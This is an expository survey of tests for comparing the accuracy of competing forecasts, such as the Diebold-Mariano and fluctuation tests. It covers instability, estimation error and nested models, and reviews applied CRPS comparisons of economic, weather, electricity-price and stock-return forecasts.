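In their applications, the choice of test sometimes mattered a lot. For 132 quarters of UK house price growth, they compared a model that uses rents with one that uses only past price growth. When they tested whether the second model had lower absolute error one quarter ahead, the one-sided p-value was 0.211 with the ordinary test and 0.036 with the modified one. For 152 quarters of US output growth, the two tests mostly agreed on whether the Survey of Professional Forecasters beat an autoregressive model. The main exception was squared error five quarters ahead, with p-values of 0.065 and 0.008, respectively. The tests differed most where the local mean varied most, as the theory predicts, but we can't tell from real data which p-value is right.

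Expected score differentials can be averaged over time in more than one way. Harvey and colleagues contrast their measure with one by Richter and Smetanina, who divide each expected differential by its standard deviation before averaging. Suppose F is better by 0.2 in a volatile half of the sample, where the standard deviation is 2, and worse by 0.2 in a calm half, where it is 0.5. The plain average is zero, but the scaled average is (−0.1 + 0.4)/2 = +0.15, which favours G. The plain average matches the usual comparison of mean scores, while scaling keeps volatile periods from dominating.

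### Whether the methods ever differed: the fluctuation test

Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, examine the whole path of relative accuracy. Their fluctuation test moves a window of w cases through the sample and calculates a statistic for each position:

$$\mathrm{FL}_s=\frac{1}{\hat\omega\sqrt w}\sum_{t=s+1}^{s+w}d_t ,\qquad s=0,1,\dots,n-w .$$

The variance estimate ω̂² comes from the full sample. The null hypothesis is that the expected differential is zero at every date, and the test rejects if the largest absolute value of FL_s exceeds a critical value. The 5% critical value is 3.01 when the window covers 30% of the sample and 3.39 when it covers 10%. Both exceed 1.96 because the largest of many statistics is more likely to be big by chance than a single one.

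In the example with means of +0.5 and −0.5, a window that lies within one half gives a statistic of about 5.5 with 120 cases and about 3.2 with 40, if the variance estimate is correct. But the shift inflates ω̂ here too. With the Bartlett estimate of 3, the statistics fall to 3.2 and 1.8, so the test will usually reject with the long window and rarely with the short one.

The window should therefore be about as long as the episode the user hopes to find. In a 2024 draft, *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, Iacone, Rossini and Viselli simulated two forecasters who observe the same predictor with independent measurement errors. The forecasters are equally accurate until the second one's error variance quadruples. The table gives rejection rates for 80 cases, with a window of 24 cases for the fluctuation test.

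| Second forecaster is worse in | Diebold-Mariano | Fluctuation |
|---|---|---|
| All 80 cases | 100% | 98.6% |
| The last 20 cases | 54.7% | 88.4% |
| The last case only | 4.7% | 3.4% |

When the error variance only doubled, but for the whole sample, the Diebold-Mariano test rejected in 92.5% of the samples and the fluctuation test in 65.8%. Searching for episodes reduces power when the difference is constant, especially with short windows. In the later version of the study, Iacone and colleagues simulated 80 independent differentials with a constant mean of 0.325 and a variance of 1.8. The Diebold-Mariano test with m = 2 rejected in 55.5% of the samples, the fluctuation test with a window of 24 in 32.5%, and the one with a window of 8 in 11.5%.

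The evidence on false rejections is less clear. Giacomini and Rossi's simulations showed distorted size for very short windows. But Iacone and colleagues found, to their surprise, that with an autoregressive coefficient of 0.5 the longer window falsely rejected 14.5% of the time in simulations, against 7.2% for the short one. Both figures come from a variance estimate with m = 2, which is too small for that much correlation.

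*A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026) describes a further problem, caused by changing volatility. The Diebold-Mariano test remains valid because it needs only the average variance over the sample, but the fluctuation test applies that average to every window. Suppose the differentials have variance 6 in one fifth of the sample and 1 elsewhere, an average of 2. The statistic for a window of 10% inside the volatile fifth then has standard deviation √3 and exceeds 3.39 in absolute value about 5% of the time. The volatile fifth contains many such windows, so the size of the whole test is above 5%. This problem is likely to arise with CRPS differentials, which tend to be larger in volatile periods.

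Demetrescu and colleagues propose a version with windows whose share of the sample shrinks to zero as n grows. This makes the test more sensitive to short episodes, and they show how to adjust it for changing volatility. They apply it to the Survey of Professional Forecasters and find that the survey typically beat simple statistical forecasts mainly in recessions, with little difference in calmer times. Their theory covers losses that are powers of a point forecast's error, so it doesn't directly cover the CRPS of a full distribution.

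### Differences that last only a few cases

One very large differential can prevent the Diebold-Mariano test from rejecting at all. If a single differential D is so large that the others hardly matter, the mean differential is D/n and the sample variance is about D²/n. The standard error is then |D|/n, and the statistic is

$$\mathrm{DM}\approx\frac{D/n}{|D|/n}=\pm1 .$$

Increasing D or changing the truncation lag does not help. Three equal shocks in a row are not significant either, with a statistic of 1.73 for m = 0 and about 1.06 for the Bartlett estimator with m = 7. Iacone and colleagues prove that the absolute value of the statistic converges to 1 when the shock grows faster than √n, even if one method is also better by a small constant amount in every other case. Shocks that grow more slowly than √n do not affect the test in large samples. The problem therefore mainly affects short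 series, such as quarterly economic data.

Their example compares the survey's forecasts of current-quarter nominal US output with a naive forecast of no growth, under squared error. From 2000 to 2019, the root mean squared errors were 0.61 for the survey and 1.29 for the naive forecast, and the Diebold-Mariano statistic was −5.76. Adding the first three quarters of 2020 increased the survey's relative advantage, with errors of 0.77 and 1.94, but the statistic fell to −1.75, which is not significant. The fluctuation test with a window of 30% also stopped rejecting, but the one with a window of 10% still rejected. In simulations with settings taken from these data, the Diebold-Mariano test rejected in 0.5% of the samples, the fluctuation test with the longer window in 1.3%, and the one with the shorter window in all of them.

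The CRPS would reduce the effect in this example but not necessarily remove it. The largest squared-error differential in 2020 was 96.8, compared with 6.0 in the two decades before. For point forecasts, a differential of 96.8 in squared error corresponds to at most 9.8 in CRPS. But the survey and the no-growth forecast were far apart in 2020, so their CRPS differential could still be large.

Iacone and colleagues suggest two diagnostics for short episodes. The S test, developed by the econometrician Donald Andrews, applies when the episode's date is known. For a single case, it squares the distance between the suspect differential and the sample mean, and rejects if the result is larger than 95% of the corresponding values for the other cases. The MAX procedure requires only a starting date for monitoring. It signals a change if the largest squared differential after that date exceeds the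 largest one before it. If nothing has changed, the largest value is equally likely to occur anywhere, so monitoring three quarters after 80 stable ones gives a false alarm with probability 3/83, or 3.6%. In the simulation where the second forecaster was worse only in the last case, the S test rejected in 42.6% of the samples and the MAX procedure in 33.5%.

Both diagnostics test whether a case was unusual, not which method is better overall, and they rejected only about 5% of the time when one forecaster was worse throughout. They also assume that the differentials have the same distribution in all stable periods. In a turbulent quarter, CRPS differentials can be unusually large even if the methods remain equally accurate, so either diagnostic may reject even though relative accuracy hasn't changed.

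Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2026), in *Comparing predictive ability in the presence of instability*, recommend leaving short periods of high instability out of the evaluation. This restores the power of the test on the remaining cases, but dropping quarters because their outcomes were extreme selects cases by outcome, just as keeping only the extreme ones does. A forecaster who rightly gave some probability to a collapse is penalised for it in the calm quarters and gets no credit for it in the crisis. Users who follow this advice should therefore report the scores for the excluded quarters next to the test result.

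### Which method is better now, and whether the ranking changed

Recent differentials matter most for the current ranking, and the choice of window again involves a trade-off. In the example with 200 cases at +0.5 followed by cases at −0.5, F becomes the better method at case 201. The expected mean changes sign 20 cases later with a window of 40, 60 cases later with a window of 120, and 200 cases later with the full sample. But the mean over 40 cases has a standard error of 0.16, compared with 0.09 for 120 cases, so a short window is often too noisy to rank two methods that differ by only 0.1.

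If the user fixes the window in advance, the ordinary test on the latest w cases is a reasonable way to judge the current ranking. A rejection by the fluctuation test is not a reliable guide to the current ranking, because the largest statistic may come from a window that ended years ago.

The result also depends on where the evaluation period starts. In the example, the expected mean differential is zero over cases 1 to 400, −0.17 over cases 101 to 400, and −0.5 over cases 201 to 400. Smetanina (2018), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests*, criticises this arbitrary dependence on the date that separates the estimation data from the evaluation data. She illustrates it with forecasts of the daily variance of IBM's stock returns from 2006 to 2016, from two volatility models that differ only in the assumed distribution of the errors.

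Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, suggest testing whether relative accuracy changed by applying standard tests for structural change to the mean of the loss differentials. If the break date is known, the test compares the means before and after that date. In the example, the means differ by 1.0 with a standard error of 0.1, so the change is easy to detect. If the date is unknown, the test searches over possible dates and needs a larger critical value.

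The null hypothesis of the structural change test is that the expected differential is constant, while that of the fluctuation test is that it is always zero. If F is better by 0.3 in every case, the fluctuation test should reject and the structural change test should not. The mean can also change without changing the ranking. If the expected differential moves from −0.5 to −0.1, F has lost most of its lead but is still better. To show a reversal, a user needs evidence of a change and mean differentials that are clearly positive on one side of it and clearly negative on the other.

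## Theory and simulations: forecasts from estimated models

Relative accuracy can also change because forecasters re-estimate their models as new data arrive. Most statistical forecasts depend on parameters estimated from past data, and comparing these forecasts can address two questions, whose answers can differ. A user may want to know which forecasts were better as issued, including estimation error, while a researcher may want to know which model would forecast better if both had their best possible parameter values.

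Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, give the example of forecasting aggregate investment from its own past, with or without an interest rate as a predictor. If the interest rate has any effect, the model that includes it forecasts better when both models use their best parameter values. But when the parameters have to be estimated, the error in estimating a weak effect may outweigh the benefit of including it.

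This trade-off can be calculated for the CRPS when the outcome is y_t = βx_t + ε_t, where x_t and ε_t are independent standard normal variables and β is small. F issues a normal distribution with mean β̂x_t and standard deviation 1, where β̂ is the least-squares estimate from R earlier cases. G ignores x_t and issues the standard normal distribution. An error of δ in the mean of either forecast raises the expected CRPS by about 0.28δ². The average of δ² is about 1/R for F and β² for G, so with R = 100 the two forecasts tie when β is about 0.1. If β is 0.05, G has the lower expected CRPS even though F uses the better model.

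### Estimation error in the mean differential

The econometrician Kenneth West worked out in 1996 how estimation affects a comparison of models. Let θ̂ be the estimated parameters of both models and θ* the values that the estimates approach as the estimation sample grows. Then approximately

$$\sqrt n\,\bar d(\hat\theta)\approx\sqrt n\,\bar d(\theta^*)+D\,\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*),$$

where D is the derivative of the expected differential with respect to the parameters. The estimation error is typically of size 1/√R, so the last term is of size √(n/R). If the forecaster estimates the parameters only once, the same error shifts all n differentials. The autocovariances measure variation around the sample mean, so they miss this shift, and the standard error is too small.

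For illustration, suppose estimation raises the variance of √n d̄ from the long-run variance ω² to (1 + n/R)ω². A nominal 5% test that uses only ω² then rejects about 17% of the time when n = R and 38% of the time when n = 4R, even though the models are equally accurate at θ*.

The extra term vanishes if the evaluation sample is very small relative to the estimation sample. It also vanishes if D is zero, which happens when the forecaster estimates the parameters by minimising the same loss that the test uses. Expected loss is flat at its minimum, so small errors in the parameters hardly change it. D is therefore zero when the parameters are estimated by least squares and the test uses squared error, or when they are estimated by minimising the mean CRPS and the test uses the CRPS.

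If the model's distribution is correct for the information it uses, maximum likelihood estimates converge to parameters that also minimise the expected CRPS, because the CRPS is proper. D is generally not zero when the model is wrong, because the two criteria can then lead to different parameters. For example, a normal distribution fitted by maximum likelihood to heavy-tailed data has a larger standard deviation than the one that minimises the expected CRPS.

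### Nested and overlapping models

The approximation fails when the two models issue the same forecast at θ*. This happens when none of the predictors that appear in only one of the models has predictive power, whether or not the models are nested. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, call models overlapping when only predictors common to both, or none at all, have predictive power.

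In the example with β = 0, F differs from G only through the estimation error β̂, and for small β̂ the differential is approximately

$$d_t\approx-\hat\beta x_t\,(2\Phi(y_t)-1)+\hat\beta^2x_t^2\,\varphi(y_t).$$

The first term averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 0.58|β̂|. The other is F's expected penalty for using a useless predictor, and it averages 0.28β̂². As R grows, β̂ approaches zero and every differential shrinks with it, as the bound on d_t implies. The mean differential and its standard error therefore both tend to zero. Their ratio is approximately

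$$\mathrm{DM}\approx Z+0.49\,\sqrt n\,|\hat\beta| ,$$

where Z is standard normal. Since |β̂| is typically of size 1/√R, the shift disappears only if n is small relative to R. With n = R, a one-sided 5% test favours F in about 2.5% of samples and G in about 11%. With n = 4R, it favours F in only about 1.5%.

These tests have the wrong size for the hypothesis that the two models are equally good. A rejection in favour of G is still correct as a comparison of the forecasts, because F's forecasts are worse unless β̂ is exactly zero.

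If the forecaster re-estimates β before each forecast, the distribution of the statistic is more complicated. Clark and McCracken derived it for squared error, and in general it depends on unknown features of the data. According to Corradi and colleagues, the standard error for overlapping models shrinks more slowly than the mean differential if the variance estimate uses Newey-West weights and a truncation lag that grows with n. The statistic then tends to zero, and the test almost never rejects.

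### Keeping the estimation window finite

Giacomini and White avoid this problem by estimating the parameters for each forecast from the latest R cases and keeping R fixed as n grows. The estimation error then never disappears, so the two forecasts never become identical and the differentials keep a positive variance. Their null hypothesis is about the forecasting methods, including the estimation of parameters. In the example with R = 100, it is true when β is about 0.1 and false when β is zero, because F's forecasts are then worse on average.

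This is the right hypothesis to test for someone who will keep using the same methods with the same window, but the result holds only for that window. With R = 400, for example, F and G tie when β is 0.05 instead of 0.1.

An expanding window, which keeps all earlier cases, does not fit this framework because the estimates converge. The differentials also change systematically as the estimates converge, which violates Assumption DM. Diebold suggests that this change may be small enough for the normal distribution to remain a good approximation.

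Rolling windows can also make the differentials correlated over time, so the standard error has to include autocovariances. Leaving them out can cause too few rejections as well as too many. In one example by Zhu and Timmermann, the statistic computed without autocovariances can have a variance close to 1/2 instead of 1 when the window is long. A nominal 5% test would then reject a true null of equal average accuracy only about 0.6% of the time.

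### Adding noise to the test statistic

Corradi and colleagues want to compare models rather than methods, without having to know whether the models overlap. They add artificial noise to both parts of the statistic:

$$\mathrm{DM}_\eta=\frac{\sqrt n\,\bar d+\eta\,\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}e_t}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2+\eta^2\,\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}e_t^2}} .$$

The e_t are random draws from a standard normal distribution, and η is a small positive number that shrinks slowly as n grows. If the differentials have a positive variance at θ*, the noise becomes negligible and the statistic behaves like the ordinary one. If the models overlap, the original numerator and denominator shrink faster than η, so only the noise terms remain, and their ratio follows the standard normal distribution. In both cases the usual critical values are valid in large samples.

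A drawback is that the test result depends partly on randomly generated noise. When the models overlap, 5% of researchers who analyse the same data will reject the null hypothesis. Corradi and colleagues suggest that a user who dislikes this can draw several sets of noise and reject only if every p-value is below 5%. With overlapping models, this makes false rejections extremely rare but reduces power against small differences.

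In the simulations, each outcome depends on the previous one. Two regression models are compared, each with one predictor and its lag. Both omit the previous outcome, so their errors are serially correlated. The table shows how often tests at the 5% level rejected under squared error, in 2,500 simulated series per setting.

| Situation | R | n | DM, m = 0 | DM, Newey-West | With added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
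| Overlapping, equally accurate | 100 | 300 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| Overlapping, equally accurate | 300 | 100 | 9.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Not overlapping, equally accurate | 100 | 100 | 16.1% | 8.2% | 7.0% |
| Not overlapping, equally accurate | 300 | 300 | 18.0% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| One model better | 100 | 100 | 98.2% | 94.8% | 77.5% |
| One model better | 300 | 300 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

The added noise brings the size closer to 5% in nearly all settings. With 100 forecasts, it also leaves power 17 percentage points below that of the Newey-West version, though Corradi and colleagues call the loss minimal. The Newey-West version's slightly larger size can explain only a small part of this gap.

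The theory applies only if the forecaster estimates the models with the same loss that the test uses, or if the evaluation sample is small relative to the estimation sample. Choosing η requires the models' estimation equations, so the method doesn't work for survey forecasts. The theory doesn't cover the CRPS, because the loss must be a smooth function of a point forecast's error. A supplement extends the method to forecasts of a single quantile, but its choice of η is ad hoc. The CRPS is an average of quantile losses over all probability levels, so an extension seems plausible, but the paper doesn't prove one.

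### A test that does not need the estimation details

The test by Demetrescu and colleagues, which uses short windows, is meant for users who know nothing about how the forecasters estimated their models. Estimation error is negligible within each window because the window is short relative to the estimation sample. Demetrescu and colleagues prove that it remains negligible when the test takes the maximum over all windows.

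The critical values come from the Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many independent values. The null hypothesis is that the models have the same expected loss at θ* in every period, so a rejection does not show which model is better on average.

The table gives the size of 5% tests under squared error with 300 forecasts. In the least-squares design, least squares minimises the same loss that the test uses. Instrumental variables, a method for estimating causal effects, does not, because the causal coefficient is often not the best one for prediction. LASSO and ridge regression shrink the coefficients towards zero. The fluctuation test uses a long window.

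| Estimation method | R | Diebold-Mariano | Fluctuation | Short windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 50 | 4.6% | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Least squares | 300 | 4.3% | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| Instrumental variables | 50 | 45.2% | 44.7% | 18.9% |
| Instrumental variables | 300 | 37.4% | 29.5% | 9.6% |
| LASSO and ridge | 50 | 27.6% | 17.2% | 15.9% |
| LASSO and ridge | 300 | 20.3% | 10.6% | 7.4% |

When Demetrescu and colleagues replaced the instrumental-variable estimates with the true coefficients, the large distortions disappeared, so estimation error was the cause. Their test greatly reduces these distortions but does not remove them when R is small. The ordinary test has better size with least squares, so their test is useful mainly when the estimation method is unknown or does not match the loss.

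The new test's power depends on how the differences change over the sample. When one predictor lost its value late in the sample, the new test rejected in 38.3% of samples with 400 forecasts and R = 300, compared with 35.6% for the Diebold-Mariano test. With 50 forecasts, the new test rejected in 2.7% of samples and the Diebold-Mariano test in 7.2%, so neither had much power. When one predictor was better early in the sample and the other late, the new test rejected in 21.0% of samples with 400 forecasts and the Diebold-Mariano test in 3.4%. When the same predictor was better throughout, the Diebold-Mariano test was clearly the most powerful.

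The theory does not cover the CRPS of a full distribution. It also requires the differentials to have a positive long-run variance at θ*, which rules out nested models whose additional predictors are useless.

So neither paper gives a proven correction for comparing estimated models by their CRPS. A user can reduce the effect of estimation error by fitting both models to minimise the CRPS, or by making the evaluation sample short relative to the estimation sample. Comparing the forecasting methods instead of the models avoids the problem.

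### Should models compete out of sample at all?

Diebold objects to using the test to compare models. He and Mariano designed it to compare forecasts, although he admits that their concluding remarks speculated briefly about models. Researchers who have the models usually set aside the later part of the data, forecast it as if in real time, and test the difference in accuracy. In his view this wastes data, because they could compare the models on the full sample.

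For two nested linear models with normal errors, the classical F-test uses every observation and is the most powerful test available. Bayesian comparison also uses all the data, through the probability that each model gives to the whole sample. For larger sets of models, Diebold recommends the Akaike and Schwarz information criteria, which penalise the number of parameters. For a linear model with normal errors, p parameters and N observations, they are equivalent to

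$$\mathrm{AIC}:\ e^{2p/N}\,\mathrm{MSE},\qquad \mathrm{SIC}:\ N^{p/N}\,\mathrm{MSE},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error within the sample and the model with the lowest value wins. With N = 100, an additional parameter has to lower the error by about 2.0% under AIC and 4.5% under SIC. These penalties guard against overfitting without setting any data aside.

Diebold still considers out-of-sample comparisons useful for studying when and why one model does better. He cites work by Rapach and colleagues, who found that stock returns were predictable in recessions but not in expansions. For data that statistical agencies revise, such comparisons should use the figures that were available at the time, which he says researchers rarely do.

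In *Comment*, a 2015 reply, Hansen and Timmermann defend out-of-sample tests as a protection against data mining, a search through many models for one that happens to look good. Adding p useless predictors to a linear model always improves its fit within the sample. If the noise has variance 1, the predictors lower the sum of squared errors by p on average within the sample but raise it by p on average in new data, so a useless model is at a disadvantage in an out-of-sample test.

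To show the effect of searching over many models, they simulated 50 observations that none of the available predictors could explain. They fitted every model with a given number of predictors and recorded how often the best one beat a model with no predictors by more than the usual 5% threshold for a single model. In sample, this happened more than 70% of the time with 25 available predictors. Out of sample, for models with four predictors, it happened 5% of the time only when the pool reached 20 predictors, which gives 4,845 possible models.

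The simulation makes full-sample tests look worse than they need to, because a researcher who reports the search can adjust the threshold for it. The out-of-sample test's advantage is that it gives readers some protection when the researcher does not report the search. This protection comes from the same bias against the larger model that makes the Diebold-Mariano test conservative for nested models. As Hansen and Timmermann point out, the case for out-of-sample testing is weaker if the researcher uses a correction that compensates larger models for their complexity.

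Out-of-sample testing also does not protect against every kind of search. In earlier work, Hansen and Timmermann found that trying different dates to split the sample can raise the rejection rate from 5% to more than 20%. They recommend reporting results both within and out of sample, since good out-of-sample results are more likely to be spurious if the model fits poorly within the sample. They also agree with Diebold that out-of-sample tests have little power to show that a model's additional coefficients differ from zero.

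Another reason to test forecast distributions out of sample is that information criteria are based on the likelihood, which corresponds to the logarithmic score. This score can rank two imperfect models differently from the CRPS. Ensembles from weather models often have no likelihood. The full-sample approach is therefore most convincing for statistical models with a known density, when the aim is to find the model closest to the truth.

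### Testing before choosing a model

Kunst (2003), in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, objects to using a test to choose the model for the next forecast. Forecasters commonly keep a simple model unless a more complex one is significantly better. He regards this as a mistake in principle, because a forecaster has to choose one model and has no reason to favour the simple one. Out-of-sample errors already penalise complexity, since estimation error makes larger models forecast worse, so adding a significance test penalises it a second time.

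According to Costantini and Kunst, choosing by AIC between two models that differ by one parameter is equivalent in large samples to a significance test at almost the 16% level. In small samples, choosing the model with the lower out-of-sample error works like a test at about 15% to 20%. Also requiring the difference in error to be significant at 5% makes the choice much more conservative.

Kunst (2003) simulated outcomes from a model with an autoregressive part, which depends on the previous outcome, and a moving-average part, which depends on the previous random shock. He fitted models with one or both parts to 100 observations and compared ten one-step-ahead forecasts by absolute error. The Diebold-Mariano test found the purely autoregressive model significantly better than the purely moving-average one in more than half of the series only when the autoregressive coefficient exceeded 0.9.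 Averaged over all the coefficient values he tried, the test found no significant difference about 90% of the time. This result reflects the small number of forecasts more than the principle of testing.

Kunst found that adding the test generally made the next forecast more accurate than choosing a model by squared error alone. The test kept the autoregressive model in most cases, and that model gave the most robust forecasts. Choosing by AIC was even more accurate when the autoregressive coefficient was above 0.5.

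The later study compared more strategies. The table shows the mean squared error of the next forecast for two of its designs with 100 observations. One candidate model is autoregressive with two lags, and the other, labeled "mixed", has one autoregressive and one moving-average term. The last three columns show strategies for choosing between the two models for each series.

| True model | Always autoregressive | Always mixed | Lower out-of-sample error | Lower error plus DM test | AIC |
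|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, two lags | 1.006 | 1.161 | 1.020 | 1.006 | 1.010 |
| Mixed | 1.147 | 0.995 | 1.017 | 1.048 | 1.003 |

Using the test to choose between models improves forecasts only when the default model, which is kept unless the test rejects it, is the right one. Otherwise it makes them worse. In simulations of nested models, the test helped mainly with 50 observations and when the simpler model was nearly correct. With 100 observations the benefit largely disappeared. Normal critical values, which are invalid for nested models, gave worse results than bootstrap critical values. AIC did about as well as the best of the tests and was much quicker to compute.

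Costantini and Kunst's evidence is more favourable to testing than their conclusion that adding a test does not systematically improve forecasts. In a design based on UK inflation, the Diebold-Mariano step reduced the reported mean squared error from 0.183 to 0.181 with 100 observations and from 0.191 to 0.183 with 200, although they write that it made forecasts worse in every variant. The protected autoregressive model was the better one in this design too.

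None of these simulations uses the CRPS, but the argument about decisions does not depend on the loss function. A forecaster with no prior reason to prefer either method, who can switch at no cost, should choose the one with the lower mean CRPS even if the difference is not significant. Kunst assumes that a more sophisticated model costs little to use, which is often true for a regression on a laptop but not for a weather service that would have to replace its forecasting system and retrain its staff. It is reasonable for the weather service to require clear evidence before switching, although the size of the improvement matters as much as its significance.

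## Studies of real forecasts that test CRPS differences

With real forecasts, nobody knows whether the two methods are equally accurate, so a reader has to judge a test result from the reported number of cases, horizon, mean scores and variance estimation method. Lerch and colleagues compared models of US output growth and inflation. Lakatos's *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* compares ways of forecasting temperature and wind at German stations. Lettner and colleagues' *Assessing the Performance-Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* compares forecasts of German electricity prices. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (Alswaidan, Jin and Varner, 2026) compares simulated distributions of daily US stock returns.

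All four studies test CRPS differences. The table gives the main comparisons, with the lower mean CRPS first.

| Forecasts | Mean CRPS | n | k | Variance estimate | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US growth, one quarter ahead | 0.292 (changing parameters), 0.330 (constant) | 106 | 1 | not stated | p at most 0.06 |
| US growth, four quarters ahead | 0.329, 0.359 (same models) | 106 | 4 | not stated | p at most 0.06 |
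| US inflation, one quarter ahead | 0.143, 0.167 (same models) | 106 | 1 | not stated | p at most 0.06 |
| US inflation, four quarters ahead | 0.156, 0.187 (same models) | 106 | 4 | not stated | p at most 0.06 |
| Temperature at 30 stations left out of training | 0.971 (regional regression), 0.996 (neural network) | 305 days | 2 | not stated | significant, one-sided 5% test |
| Electricity prices | 15.98 (with load and generation data), 16.87 (without) | one year | 1 day | Bartlett, lag n^(1/4) | significant in 2023; scores are for 2024 |
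| Stock returns | 1.0393 (hidden Markov model), 1.0440 (GARCH) | 572 days | no fixed horizon | Bartlett, bandwidth 8 | not significant |

### US growth and inflation, 1985 to 2011

The baseline model of Lerch and colleagues predicts growth from its previous two values, or inflation from its previous four, with constant coefficients and constant volatility. The competing model lets the coefficients and volatility drift from quarter to quarter. For each quarter, they estimated the models on the data available at the time and scored the forecasts against the second published figure. The model with changing parameters had a lower mean CRPS in all four comparisons, by 8% to 17%.

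They report only that the two-sided p-values lay between 0.00 and 0.06, a range consistent with quite different confidence intervals. For growth one quarter ahead, the mean differential is −0.038. A p-value of 0.06 would imply a standard error of 0.020 and a 95% interval from −0.078 to 0.002. A p-value of 0.005 would imply an interval from −0.065 to −0.012.

The missing lag matters too. Lerch and colleagues don't say whether they used the rectangular estimator or the Bartlett variant by Diks and colleagues for these forecasts. If the differentials had autocorrelations of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at lags 1 to 3 over 106 quarters, a p-value of 0.06 from the rectangular estimator at k = 4 would become 0.02 with the variant. With the same autocorrelations at k = 1, a p-value of 0.06 from the variant would become 0.02 with the rectangular estimator.

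The logarithmic score gave a clearly different result only for growth four quarters ahead. The model with changing parameters again had the better mean, 1.019 against 1.120, but the p-value was 0.37. The weakest tenth of quarters, those with growth below 0.1%, may explain the high p-value. In those quarters the model's mean logarithmic score was 3.323, compared with 2.010 for the baseline, so it must have been better by about 0.26 on average in the others. This combination of a few large losses and many small gains produces a large standard error. The same quarters affected the CRPS much less, with means of 0.970 for the model with changing parameters and 0.870 for the baseline.

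Those restricted means select cases by outcome, so they are not evidence that the baseline forecasts recessions better. For inflation, they absurdly make all four models in the study appear to predict high inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter. The threshold-weighted CRPS, with all its weight on growth below 0.1%, avoids this problem. The model with changing parameters scores better on it at both horizons (0.052 against 0.062 one quarter ahead, and 0.062 against 0.068 four quarters ahead).

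The evidence therefore supports the claim that letting parameters change over time improved these forecasts. Part of the gain probably came from the spread of the distributions, since the constant-volatility models generally gave wider intervals, which widened further after data revisions in 1992 and 1996. Adding unemployment and a short-term interest rate to the models did not help. For growth one quarter ahead, these larger models had a mean CRPS of 0.385 with constant parameters and 0.359 with changing ones, both worse than the baseline. Lerch and colleagues suspect overfitting. The baseline is a special case of the model with changing parameters, so the tests are easiest to defend as comparisons of the forecasts as issued.

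### Four versions of the test on the same survey data

Krüger and Plett, in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, show how much the version of the test can matter with about 40 cases. They test differences in the interval score, not the CRPS, although they could have used the CRPS because the survey forecasts are whole distributions. The interval score for an 80% interval depends only on the 10% and 90% quantiles, so their results don't cover the rest of the distribution.

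One study compared two ways of attaching uncertainty to forecasts of annual US output growth and inflation. The first averaged the probabilities stated by participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The second built intervals from the survey's point forecasts and past forecast errors at similar horizons. The study covered eight horizons, from 6.5 to 97.5 weeks before the end of the target year, with one case per year and 36 to 42 cases per horizon.

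Averaged over all horizons, the error-based intervals scored 2.66 for inflation and 4.07 for growth, while the survey's intervals scored 3.35 and 4.48. The survey's inflation intervals averaged 2.25 points wide, compared with 1.25 for the error-based ones. These survey intervals contained the outcome 86% of the time instead of the intended 80%, so the participants had overstated their uncertainty.

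Krüger and Plett also averaged each year's score differences over the eight horizons, which left 33 complete years, and ran four versions of the test on these yearly averages.

| Variance estimate | Critical values | p-value, growth | p-value, inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newey-West, lag chosen from the data | normal | 0.050 | 0.000 |
| Rectangular, k − 1 rule, with small-sample correction | normal | 0.047 | 0.000 |
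| Equally weighted cosine | Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.192 | 0.000 |
| No autocorrelation | Student t | 0.055 | 0.001 |

The cosine version is a fixed-smoothing test, closely related to the periodogram test. For growth, its p-value of 0.192 corresponds to a statistic of about 1.57, while the Newey-West p-value of 0.050 corresponds to 1.96. The cosine test's larger standard error explains only part of the difference in p-values, because even a statistic of 1.96 would have a p-value of 0.12 with that test's 4 degrees of freedom.

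Krüger and Plett conclude that the best version of the test is not obvious here. At the four shortest horizons, the first-order autocorrelation of the differences was small or negative. At the four longest it was below 0.36, and few of the estimates differed significantly from zero. Simulations favour the ordinary corrected test when one-step-ahead differences are uncorrelated, which is roughly the situation at the short horizons, but 40 cases are too few to rule out moderate persistence.

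The inflation result holds under every version of the test, but the growth result is borderline. The survey's August 2020 interval for growth in 2021 also had unusual weight because it was more than 15 points wide. That width added more than 15 to the survey's score for that case, compared with an average score of 4.48.

To make fuller use of the data, Krüger and Plett fitted the error-based method for both variables in each year on all the other years, including later ones. The intervals for 1985 therefore use forecast errors from the following decades, which the survey's participants could not have known. This probably gives the method only a small advantage because it has few parameters, but no one could have issued its forecasts at the time.

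### What the 2026 comparisons measure

Lakatos trained the weather models on 69 temperature stations and tested them at these and 30 others. The models correct a 50-member ensemble forecast issued once a day, two days ahead, so consecutive forecast periods overlap by one day and the k − 1 rule gives m = 1. Lakatos notes that the test can account for temporal dependence, but specifies neither the estimator nor the lag. If the daily differentials had an autocorrelation of 0.2 at lag 1 and a one-sided 5% test ignored it, the test would reject a true null hypothesis about 8% of the time. Möller and Grupe's finding that the original test works well for station temperatures is reassuring, but it doesn't show which estimator or lag Lakatos used.

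Some of the significant differences are so small that they would rarely justify replacing a forecasting system. At the stations used for training, with only the ensemble mean and spread as inputs, a transformer network had a mean CRPS of 1.002, significantly better than the simpler neural network's 1.006. For wind speed at stations left out of training, a regression fitted to clusters of similar stations had a mean CRPS of 0.835, significantly better than the simpler network's 0.841, and it beat that network on 59% of days.

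A significant result also depends on which forecast is used for comparison. Lakatos combined a regression fitted separately at each station with one of three neural networks, using weights that vary with altitude. For all three networks, this was significantly better than using a single weight at the stations left out of training. For the simplest network, the mean CRPS was 0.881 with varying weights and 0.905 with a single weight, but the network alone had a lower mean, 0.874.

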